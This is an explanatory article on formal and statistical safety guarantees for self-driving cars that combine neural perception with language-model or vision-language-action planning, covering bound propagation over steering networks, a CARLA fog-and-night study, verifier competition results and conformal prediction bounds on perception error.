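# Formal safety guarantees for cars that combine neural perception with language-model planning

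## What a formal guarantee says about a car driven by learned models

Most of the recent systems for automated driving use neural networks for part of the work of turning sensor readings into motion. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Some research systems also use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to choose the manoeuvre. Formal verification is an older discipline, used in chip design and safety-critical software, in which engineers write a specification (a mathematical description of the required behaviour) and then prove that a design meets it. The resulting formal guarantee is a statement, proved from stated assumptions, that a property holds for every case in a defined set, or with at least a stated probability.

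Formal guarantees are hard to apply to learned models because nobody writes a specification for what a network learns from examples. Researchers have still obtained guarantees for parts of cars that use these models. How useful each guarantee is depends on which part it covers and what the proof assumes.

### From a camera frame to a trajectory

Suppose the front camera captures a van standing half in the lane ahead. In a modular stack, which *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats as typical of industrial systems, four programs handle the frame in turn. Neural perception turns the pixels, lidar (laser ranging) data and other readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where the moving objects will go. Planning computes a trajectory, the sequence of future positions and headings for the car to follow. Control converts the trajectory into steering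 and braking.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model in the planning stage. Its software converts the object list into English sentences that give, for example, the lane, distance and speed of a car ahead. The language model returns a short ranked list of manoeuvres, each a pair such as "decelerate" and "follow lane", and a conventional planner works out the path. The language model receives information about other vehicles only as text. If perception places a van 3 m too far away, the text gives the wrong distance, and the language model does not correct the error even if its reasoning is sensible.

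A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces most of this chain with a single model that takes camera images and text and outputs a trajectory, often with written reasoning. Alpamayo, a family of VLAs from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is the test bed for much of the research on driving models that reason in text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a version that converts each 448-by-280-pixel frame into 160 tokens, the numerical units a language model processes, so each token represents a 28-by-28-pixel square. The model processes these tokens together with the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation, here perhaps about nudging left to clear the van.

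Another network, the action expert, then produces the motion. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it starts from random noise and refines it in steps into values for acceleration and curvature, using the internal state that the language model has built up from the images and the explanation. Equations of motion convert those values into 64 positions and headings at intervals of a tenth of a second. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) divides the whole pass into preprocessing, reasoning, action generation and postprocessing. The whole pass took 99 milliseconds in NVIDIA's road tests.

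This path contains no list of objects with distances in metres. To verify a modular stack, an engineer can state a bound on the numbers in the object list and reason from it, but a VLA leaves only the pixels, the text and the trajectory to inspect. The trajectory is the most useful of these. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that software can check a trajectory for collisions and for departures from the drivable area, whereas direct steering and throttle commands are hard to constrain. The text is more doubtful, because Guan and colleagues list explanations that do not match the action, and language that represents metric distances poorly, among the risks of VLAs.

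### The form of a guarantee

The guarantees that researchers offer for such systems share one skeleton:

*For every world that satisfies assumptions A, system S satisfies property P.*

Statistical versions add "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small number chosen by the engineer. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and returns yes or no. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the same relation as E, M ⊨ P ("in environment E, model M satisfies P"), and includes E to make the assumptions visible.

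A car can crash even when the proof about it is correct. The road may violate the assumptions A, the system S may leave out a part of the car that mattered, or the property P may be weaker than "does not crash". For instance, *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) proves bounds on a network that only steers, in a simulator, while a separate controller holds the speed constant, so its results don't apply to braking.

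Manufacturers already limit their promises by declaring an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed the system. Ghalan and colleagues treat a highway loop and an urban arterial as two such domains and expect different results from them. A proof's assumptions are usually narrower and odder than the domain. A domain might be "urban roads in daylight", while Lin and colleagues, to work out where other cars could be, assume that no other vehicle accelerates at more than 12 m/s².

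Seshia and colleagues want designers to find assumptions that the car can check as it drives. This checking is done by a runtime monitor, which is any program that checks a system's inputs or outputs while it operates. A car can monitor its own speed and deceleration quite well, but it has no comparable instrument for confirming that its perception system has not failed to detect someone.

### Four kinds of claim

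A proof over a set of inputs covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tested. Fog can have any strength from none to full, and testing can sample only finitely many of those strengths. Ghalan and colleagues instead compute a range that contains the network's output at every strength. For a passenger, this would mean that the network's steering stays within the computed range in any fog in the set and at any camera position the proof covers. This is a stronger guarantee than testing can give, but it applies only to inputs in the set, and a muddy lens is probably outside it.

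Such proofs take more computation as the network grows. For large perception networks, researchers often settle for a statistical bound. They measure the error on held-out examples and derive a bound that holds with a chosen probability, for instance by conformal prediction. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares using such a bound to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can stay legal by keeping the reading 5 below the speed limit.

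A passenger should ask what the probability refers to. If a car processes ten frames a second, a bound that holds for 99% of frames fails once every ten seconds on average. A bound that holds for 99% of whole trips is much stronger, although δ is 0.01 in both cases. Either bound applies to driving that resembles the held-out examples. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions of training or calibration and those of use, can invalidate it without any visible sign.

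Enforcement while driving filters the learned model's proposals without changing the model. For each manoeuvre that the language model proposes, Lin and colleagues compute the car's reachable set, which is all the states that a vehicle could be in at a given time under stated assumptions. They exclude states in which the car would overlap with space that other road users may occupy. If no state remains at some point in the planning horizon, the software rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next. If every manoeuvre fails, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a standstill. A poor language model makes the ride slower and less comfortable, but it does not weaken the safety guarantee. The guarantee still depends on perception, because Lin and colleagues take the predicted positions of all obstacles as given. For VLAs too, according to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed constraints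 come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model, while training methods only encourage the behaviour that their designers want.

Agreement between outputs is the weakest of the four claims. If the screen shows that the car is slowing for a cyclist and the planned trajectory slows down, the two outputs agree even if there is no cyclist. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of explanation and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because they cited things that the images did not support. Among the 100 pairs with a reliable explanation, they found nine unsafe trajectories, two of which matched their explanation. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but its absence does not mean the car is safe.

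### What there is to verify

A verification objective is the precise property that researchers want a method to establish. Six objectives recur, ranging roughly from sensing to the car's behavior on the road.

- Perception outputs should be stable, so that an object does not vanish or change class from one frame to the next. In the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, as *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) recounts, sensors detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class and so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path. Consistency constraints, rules about which outputs may occur together, aim at this objective because a program can check them without knowing the true state of the road.
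- Perception error should stay within a bound. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 m margin on positions obtained by combining several sensors.
- The trajectory should be free of collisions. Seshia and colleagues phrase this as a minimum distance from any other object while the car is in motion.
- The trajectory should comply with traffic rules, such as the German rule that a driver must be able to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Researchers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time.
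- The reasoning and the trajectory should agree. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) took 155 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, and the trajectory ended on the stated side in only 71.
- The risk of the whole vehicle should be acceptable. Mileage alone is a slow way to show this. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, on which a car would need some 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate an improvement at the 5% significance level.

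Meeting one objective does little to ensure the others. Perception can consistently misclassify a cyclist as a signpost throughout the car's approach, and a trajectory can avoid every reported obstacle but hit an unreported one. The last objective is the one that matters to the public. Inferring it from the other five requires measuring how often their assumptions fail on real roads, however good the proofs are.

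### The specification problem

P is fairly easy to write down for a trajectory. For perception, we would like P to be "the network reports a pedestrian exactly when there is one", but nobody knows how to express that mathematically. A colour frame of 448 by 280 pixels is a list of 376,320 numbers, and a specification would have to state which such lists show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) observes that every such list is technically an image, but that few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones do. A method that could identify pedestrians from the numbers without error would itself solve perception, so there would be no need to verify a network.

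*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but finds each part as impossible to specify as the pedestrian. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls a formal specification for perception components "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. In practice, engineers specify the concept by supplying examples of it in the training set, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes. A proof cannot start from these examples because they don't define the correct output for a new image.

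Researchers have several ways around this, each with a drawback. The most common is to prove that small changes to the pixels of a known image do not change the output much. Ghalan and colleagues object that a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night-time version of the scene also includes images that no camera could form. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes stating invariants instead, such as object permanence, which constrain the outputs over time without defining the objects. *CAMUS* includes a simulator in the proof. A pedestrian in the simulator is a parameter that the engineer sets, so P can be expressed, but the guarantee covers only pedestrians as the simulator draws them.

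Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car rather than that of the learned component. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from any object" can be written without defining a pedestrian. This is good advice for writing P, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to perception. The car still has to measure that distance with its sensors, so a guarantee about a planner still has to assume that perception is accurate.

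There is no formula for a language model's good judgement either. To measure reasoning quality when training Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's developers had another AI model grade each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. A 3 meant that the behaviour was roughly correct but the reasoning was incomplete or slightly wrong. Such grades can guide training, but they can't serve as a premise in a formal proof. The manoeuvre itself can be defined formally. Lin and colleagues translate "stop" into a formula that requires the car's speed to eventually come within 0.1 m/s of zero and stay there, but the formula doesn't cover whether it was a good moment to stop.

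### Stopping at 50 km/h

A car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards a stationary obstacle. It needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². During the reaction it covers 13.9 × 0.5 ≈ 6.9 m. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 193/12 ≈ 16.1 m. The total stopping distance is about 23 m. Lin and colleagues use the same formula, extended to a moving vehicle ahead, as their safe-distance rule. With their reaction time of 0.4 s, the car in this example would stop in 21.6 m.

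In the terms used above, P is "the car stops before it reaches the obstacle", and S is a controller that starts to react when the reported distance falls to 23 m. The assumptions A are a speed of at most 13.9 m/s, a reaction time of at most 0.5 s, braking of at least 6 m/s², a stationary obstacle, and a perception system that reports the obstacle in time and at its true distance. The proof adds the distance the car travels during the reaction to its braking distance, which gives about 23 m at these limits. It holds whenever the assumptions do, because a lower speed, a faster reaction or stronger braking can only shorten the stop. On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 m/s², the braking assumption fails and the car would need 31 m.

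If the reported distance is 3 m too long, the controller reacts at a reported 23 m when only 20 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h. Adding 3 m to the margin, so that the controller reacts at a reported 26 m, restores the guarantee under the weaker and more believable assumption that the error never exceeds 3 m. The margin must also cover delay. The car travels 1.4 m in each tenth of a second that perception fails to report the obstacle, so an object that drops out of the list for half a second at the wrong moment uses up 6.9 m, more than twice the distance error.

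If the 3 m figure comes from a statistical bound that holds with 99% probability, the proof cannot guarantee the stop with more than 99% probability, even if the arithmetic after it is exact. A bound on distance error also covers only obstacles that perception reports. If the network never detects an obstacle, it reports no distance for it, and the extra 3 m don't protect against hitting it.

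## Proving a steering network safe across fog, night and low sun

The stopping-distance proof had to take the accuracy of perception as given. A network that steers directly from camera pixels doesn't output distances, so a proof about it has to cover the network's own computation. Ghalan and colleagues did this in September 2026 for four small networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They calculated how much fog, night or a low sun could change each network's steering, at every strength of the disturbance, and compared the results with simulated laps.

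### Four networks on two roads

The networks steered a simulated Tesla Model 3 at a constant 20 mph (8.94 m/s) and issued five commands a second. The only sensor was a front camera. The car drove a highway loop in both directions and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial with tighter corners. A conventional controller took over at the arterial's two intersections, and Ghalan and colleagues excluded those stretches from every measurement.

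Each road had a clear-trained network, which learned only from clear conditions, and a mixed-trained network, which also learned from fog, night and low sun. All four networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The smallest network has 5,152 neurons, and the largest has 101,888 in only five layers. The design was kept shallow because adding layers at the same neuron count made the computed bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider.

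### Bounding what a network can output

Bound propagation takes a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that the output cannot leave. A toy network with one input *s*, between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how:

*a* = ReLU(2*s* − 1)

*b* = ReLU(*s*)

steering = *a* − *b*

The steering is 0 − 0 = 0 at *s* = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0 at *s* = 1, so testing only the two ends would reveal no problem. But at *s* = 0.5 it is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

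The crudest method tracks the range of each neuron separately. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This range is correct but loose, because it allows *a* = 1 together with *b* = 0, which no value of *s* produces. CROWN, the algorithm in the CARLA study, also tracks how each neuron depends on the input. It bounds the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. For *a*, the upper line is *s* and the lower line can be 0. The other neuron never receives a negative input, so *b* is exactly *s*. Subtracting gives a steering value between −*s* and 0, and therefore between −1 and 0. The upper bound is now exact, but the lower bound is still twice as far from zero as the true minimum.

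Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into pieces. For *s* from 0 to 0.5, the first neuron is off and the steering is −*s*. For *s* from 0.5 to 1, the first neuron is on and the steering is (2*s* − 1) − *s*, or *s* − 1. Both pieces give a range of −0.5 to 0, which is exact. This proves the network safe for a tolerance of 0.6, which the calculation could not do without splitting. A full solver keeps splitting the pieces that fail until they all pass, it finds a real counterexample, or time runs out.

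Ghalan and colleagues cut the range of strengths into 16 pieces at each camera position. With only four pieces, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance. The computed range can be too wide but never too narrow, so the method may fail to certify a safe network but cannot certify an unsafe one.

### One dial in place of thousands of pixels

The highway networks receive a colour image of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. Proofs about small pixel changes usually let each number vary independently within a set called a pixel ball. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, used a handwritten digit to show why pixel balls are poorly suited to physical changes. By the usual measure of distance, a brightened copy of the digit was 17.16 from the original and a copy with random noise was 16.02 from it. Any ball around the original that includes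 the brightened copy therefore includes the noisy one too, although it's much less clear that a network should read the noisy one correctly. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proposed verifying over transformations such as a change of brightness instead.

Limiting the proof to smaller pixel changes doesn't always produce a useful guarantee. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 234,136 parameters trained to find the centre of a LEGO road in images 112 pixels wide. When each pixel could change by up to 0.001 on the normalised scale, the computed horizontal position of the centre ranged from pixel 9 to pixel 107. At 0.01, the range covered the whole image. Ranges this wide may come from an unstable network or a loose calculation, and either way they prove nothing useful about steering.

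For each camera position, Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered the scene twice, once clear and once in the disturbed condition, and defined a family of images between the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s* (*x*_condition − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1

A pixel with brightness 0.8 in the clear image and 0.4 in fog has brightness 0.6 at *s* = 0.5, and *s* sets the brightness of every other pixel in the same way. The solver therefore has one unknown instead of 7,056. Splitting one range into 16 pieces takes little computation, whereas halving each of 7,056 ranges would produce 2 to the power of 7,056 pieces. This family of images also excludes the random speckle that makes up most of a pixel ball.

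They had first tried more physical alternatives. A standard fog formula explained about 85% of the variation in CARLA's foggy images, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. Real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather came from separate drives, so the viewpoint changed along with the weather. CARLA's rain varies randomly over time, which a line between two images cannot represent.

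Blending a clear render with a foggy one doesn't reproduce real fog, in which contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog removes 90% of the contrast of a distant lane marking. Fog of half the density would remove 68%, but the half-strength blend removes only 45%. A nearby marking that loses 10% in full fog would lose about 5% either way, so no single fog density produces the blended image. The night family is even less realistic. CARLA switches on the headlights at night, so the image halfway between day and night shows a half-daylit road under half-strength headlights. The bounds are valid for all these images. Whether they carry over to real fog depends on whether the network steers similarly on the blended images and in real fog, and the study made that comparison only with CARLA's own fog at full strength.

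### From lane width to a steering limit

The limit for the bounds is the car's clearance within its lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side.

Suppose the steering is off by a constant angle *e*, in radians. A car with wheelbase *L* at speed *v* then turns at an unwanted rate of *ve*/*L*. After *t* seconds its heading is off by *vet*/*L*, and it drifts sideways at *v* times that angle. Adding up the drift over *T* seconds gives a sideways offset of

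*y* = *v*²*T*²*e* / 2*L*

Setting *y* to 0.668 m, with *v* = 8.94 m/s, *L* = 3.005 m and *T* = 1.85 s, gives the largest tolerable error:

*e* = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians ≈ 0.84°

The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70° maximum, and on that scale the limit is 0.0120. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 40 mph, with the same *T*, it would be 0.21°.

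All of these inputs are measurements of the car or the road except *T*, the reaction horizon, which is how long a steering error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted *T* on the highway, from the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and reused the value on the arterial. The verdicts therefore depend on this calibration as well as on the proof. If *T* were 1.5 s, roughly the human reaction time to a surprise, the limit would be 1.28°. Ghalan's team reports that every highway verdict holds over a 1.7-fold range of horizons that includes 1.5 s, but this check does not cover the arterial.

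The limit describes a sustained error, so they compare it with the average change in steering over the lap. At each camera position, they bound how much the network's steering can differ from its steering on the clear image. They then average these changes and certify the network if no choice of strengths pushes the average past 0.0120. The arterial has 133 positions, about 14 m or 1.6 s apart, and the strength may differ at each one.

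Ghalan and colleagues contrast the few minutes that the bound takes on one graphics processor with the 10^133 possible combinations of ten strengths at 133 positions. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Because the average is a sum, its worst combination is the worst of the ten strengths at each position, which anyone could find by running the network on 1,330 stored images. The bound also covers the strengths in between, which is a real gain over a sweep but a much smaller one than the comparison implies.

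Averaging can also hide a long run of large errors. Suppose the steering changes by three times the limit at ten positions in a row and not at all elsewhere. The average is 30/133, or 0.23 of the limit, so the network passes. Yet the error lasts about 16 s, and by the formula above the car would use up its margin in 1.1 s unless the network corrected the drift. Ghalan and colleagues first tested the single worst frame, but that test rejected networks that drove cleanly, whatever the threshold, so they chose the average, which matched the laps better. The claim that the car stays in its lane when the average change is below 0.84° therefore rests on empirical evidence.

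### Where the bounds and the laps agree

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre, against a budget of 2.19 ft (0.668 m), and the bound's verdict. Clear conditions have no verdict because the clear image is the reference, which makes the change zero by definition.

| Road and network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
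| Highway, clear-trained | 0.91 ft | 1.32 ft, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.39 ft | 0.37 ft, certified | 0.85 ft, certified | 0.54 ft, certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 1.37 ft | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 1.30 ft | 1.95 ft, not certified | 1.00 ft, not certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

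The bound's prediction matched how the network drove in ten of the twelve cases that have a verdict, and no certified network left its lane. The most impressive match is the highway network trained in clear conditions, which the bound correctly predicted would cope with fog even though it had never trained on it. All six highway cases matched, but they are the easier test because the horizon came from highway laps. On the arterial, four of six matched.

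In the two disagreements, the mixed-trained arterial network drove acceptably in fog and at night but did not get a certificate. Loose bounds are not the reason, because Ghalan and colleagues found specific patterns that push the average to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. In these patterns, the strength of the fog or darkness changes from one position to the next. CARLA applies one strength to the whole road, so no lap could contain such a pattern. Real fog does come in patches, but each patch is very unlikely to have the worst density for its position.

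The certification results for the arterial road are also odd. The network was certified for low sun, where the car's worst excursion equalled the whole budget to two decimal places, but not for night, where the worst excursion was less than half as large.

### Failures between the tested strengths

The study's main claim concerns the clear-trained network on the arterial. At full strength, the average change in steering was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have certified the network in both conditions. But as in the toy network, the average exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths. It peaked at 1.01 times the limit in fog, at *s* = 0.41, and at 1.87 times in low sun, at *s* = 0.60.

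Ghalan and colleagues think this explains why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. But the car drove those laps in CARLA's full-strength fog and low sun, at *s* = 1, where the computed change was within the limit, so too large a change at *s* = 0.41 cannot have pushed it out of its lane. It seems that the averaged criterion can pass a condition in which the car fails, perhaps because averaging hides one bad corner. The clear-trained highway network in low sun looks similar. It left its lane, although no single strength broke the limit and only a pattern that varied along the road did.

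The intermediate failures are therefore predictions that nobody has tested by driving, which Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work. The low-sun prediction is more robust than the fog prediction. With a horizon of 1.84 s instead of 1.85 s, the fog figure would drop to the limit, and at 1.5 s it would be 0.66. The low-sun figure at 1.5 s would be 1.23, still above the limit. The two patterns that made the mixed-trained network lose its certificates would fall below 0.8.

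Success on the highway also transferred poorly to the arterial. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more mixed-condition networks for the arterial and drove 83 laps against a stricter standard, but none passed. They attribute the difference to the road, whose tightest curves have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. All of these results cover only steering, at 20 mph.

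### The size of network that solvers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen tools performed on shared problems in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined form of CROWN with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proof or counterexample. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on it, though some of them allowed only a single pixel to vary.

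Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition included vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, which share their basic architecture with language models. Although each colour value could change by only 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers, because they had removed most cases with counterexamples. No tool proved any of the 45 problems about recognising traffic signs, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

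The set of inputs matters at least as much. One group of networks, with up to 68 million parameters, generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance and then estimates the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems on these networks, where only five input numbers vary. The CARLA study also benefits from having few varying inputs. Scores can also be high because the inputs vary over a very small range. Solvers settled 99 of 100 problems about a moving camera, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

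The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produced it. In a competition between verification tools, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from fourth-placed NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. In the longer term, they want to require tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

Driving VLAs are built from transformers and have some 10 to 34 billion parameters, at least seventy times as many as VGG16. Researchers are working on splitting the verification calculation across many processors, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Even with more processors, the bounds would still widen through dozens of layers, and again through each step in which the action expert refines its noise into a trajectory.

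Written reasoning adds another difficulty because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to try every one. The paper concludes that practical verification needs input sets with a compact description, which the single dial provides for images. Nobody has an equivalent dial for all the camera images and text prompts a VLA might receive.

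### Verifying only the last layers

An older approach to the size problem leaves most of the network out of the proof. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to an Audi network that read camera images and suggested the next waypoint and heading, as a backup to conventional perception. The aim was to show that the network would never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

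Researchers ran the network on training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a layer near the output. These ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. They then trained a small classifier to tell, from the same neurons, whether the road bends to the right. An exact solver showed that no neuron values within the recorded limits make the classifier report a right-hand bend while the network steers far left.

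The proof does not cover how pixels become neuron values. It assumes that every image on the road produces values within the recorded limits, and a runtime monitor has to check this and raise a warning when values fall outside them. The proved property is also much weaker than a tolerance of 0.84°. Cheng and colleagues could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspected the network itself was at fault. They could not attempt proofs about traffic in adjacent lanes, because the classifier did little better than chance. The late layers had probably discarded information about that traffic because it was not needed to predict the waypoint.

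The classifier can also miss a right-hand bend. If γ is the probability that an image shows such a bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. Engineers have to estimate γ from examples.

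## Bounding camera error statistically and proving the rest

The Audi study relied mainly on proof and used examples to obtain a single probability. Researchers more often measure the whole perception network's error on examples and apply proof only to the controller and the car's motion, which they can describe with equations. This avoids analysing the network's layers, so the network's size no longer limits the proof.

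### Perception contracts

According to Quanta Magazine, Sayan Mitra's team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign starts by assuming that the vehicle would be safe if it had a perfect picture of its surroundings, then determines how much error perception adds. The result is a perception contract, a commitment that the network's output will stay within a specified range. The controller then allows for the largest error the contract permits. The team has used this method to prove the safety of lane tracking in cars and of landing systems in aircraft.

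Such a proof holds only if the error stays in range. How often a real network's error does so has to be measured, and Mitra offers a separate, statistical guarantee for this. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts cannot quantify the safety of a system that does not meet them. The approach therefore depends on a trustworthy way to derive a bound from measured errors.

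### From 999 errors to a bound

Split conformal prediction is one such way. Engineers set aside examples that they did not use to train the network and for which they know the truth, and record the size of the network's error on each. They sort these *N* calibration errors from smallest to largest. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *N* + 1 errors, the probability that it is no larger than the *k*th smallest calibration error is at least *k*/(*N* + 1). For a bound that fails with probability at most α, they therefore choose

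*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 calibration errors and a failure rate of 1%, *k* is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the bound is the 990th smallest error, with nine calibration errors above it. The next error exceeds the bound only if it ranks among the ten largest of all 1,000, which has a probability of 1%. If the bound is 0.4 m, the controller has to allow for errors of up to 0.4 m. With fewer than 99 calibration errors, *k* is larger than the number of errors, so there is no finite bound at this failure rate.

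None of this depends on how the network works or on the shape of its error distribution. An inaccurate network gets a large error bound, but the bound is still valid.

Every rank is equally likely under an assumption called exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same driving conditions satisfy this assumption. Consecutive frames of one video violate it because each frame resembles its neighbours. Distribution shift, such as calibrating on summer images and then driving on a winter road, also violates it.

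The 99% probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so an unlucky calibration set can give a bound that fails more than 1% of the time. With 999 independent calibration errors, the true failure rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of calibrations. The probability is also an average over all kinds of scene. If 1% of cases occur at night, the network's error could exceed the bound in every one of them and still meet the guarantee, provided that it never did so by day.

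### A bound per frame is not a bound per journey

Suppose the error stays within its bound in each frame with probability 99%, and a manoeuvre lasts 100 frames, or ten seconds at ten frames a second. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The probability that the error exceeds its bound in at least one frame is therefore at most 100 × 1% = 100%, which is true of any probability and so gives no guarantee for the manoeuvre.

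The share of manoeuvres with no failures depends on how the failures cluster. It would be about 37% (0.99^100) if failures were independent, and 99% if they all fell in the same 1% of manoeuvres. The per-frame guarantee is compatible with either, and even with one failure in every manoeuvre.

Engineers could demand a failure rate of 0.01% per frame, so that the rates sum to 1% over 100 frames. But a finite error bound at that rate needs at least 9,999 calibration runs, and the bound would be close to the largest error recorded.

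A better solution is to calibrate on whole trajectories. Each run's score is its largest error in any frame. With 999 runs, the 990th smallest score bounds the error in every frame of a new run at once, with probability 99%. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the ranking only compares whole runs.

This uses a lot of data, since the 999 runs contain 99,900 frames but yield only 999 scores. The bound is also larger than necessary for most of the run, because the worst moment sets it for every moment. The guarantee covers only runs of the same length with the same controller and the same distribution of starting points. A new controller would take the car to different places, where the camera would make different errors. Longer journeys have the original problem, since 100 such runs in a row last 17 minutes and the union bound over them is again 100%.

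### Why the bound should depend on the car's state

Two papers try to avoid applying the worst moment's error bound everywhere. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) published *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, and Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) followed it with the longer *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. An earlier method gave each time step its own bound, which helps if errors depend on time. Geng and colleagues argue that errors more often depend on the car's state, meaning its position, speed and heading. For instance, images blur at high speed, and lidar beams reflect off surfaces at particular angles.

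In a toy lane-keeper, a camera estimates the car's sideways offset from the lane centre, and at each step the controller corrects half of the reported offset. Each step therefore halves the true offset but can add as much as half of the camera's error. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 m while the car is within 0.2 m of the centre and at most 0.4 m further out, and the car has 0.3 m to spare.

A single bound on the camera's error has to be 0.4 m to cover the zone where the camera is poor. If the car starts up to 0.2 m off, it could be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 m off after one step and 0.35 m after two, so the proof fails. With a separate bound for each zone, the car is at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 m off after one step and 0.125 m after two. It never reaches the zone where the camera is poor, so the proof succeeds with the same camera.

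To find such zones in a real system, the researchers divide the state space into boxes. For each box, they record the largest error in each calibration run while the car was inside, then apply the conformal formula to these errors. They assign each box a share of the permitted failure probability, so the union bound sums over a handful of boxes instead of dozens of time steps.

Adding boxes does not always help, because each box then gets a smaller share of the total allowed failure rate, which can loosen its bound. If 1,500 calibration runs all pass through every box and the total allowed failure rate is 5%, a single box would use the 75th largest score as its bound, while seven boxes with equal shares would each use the tenth largest.

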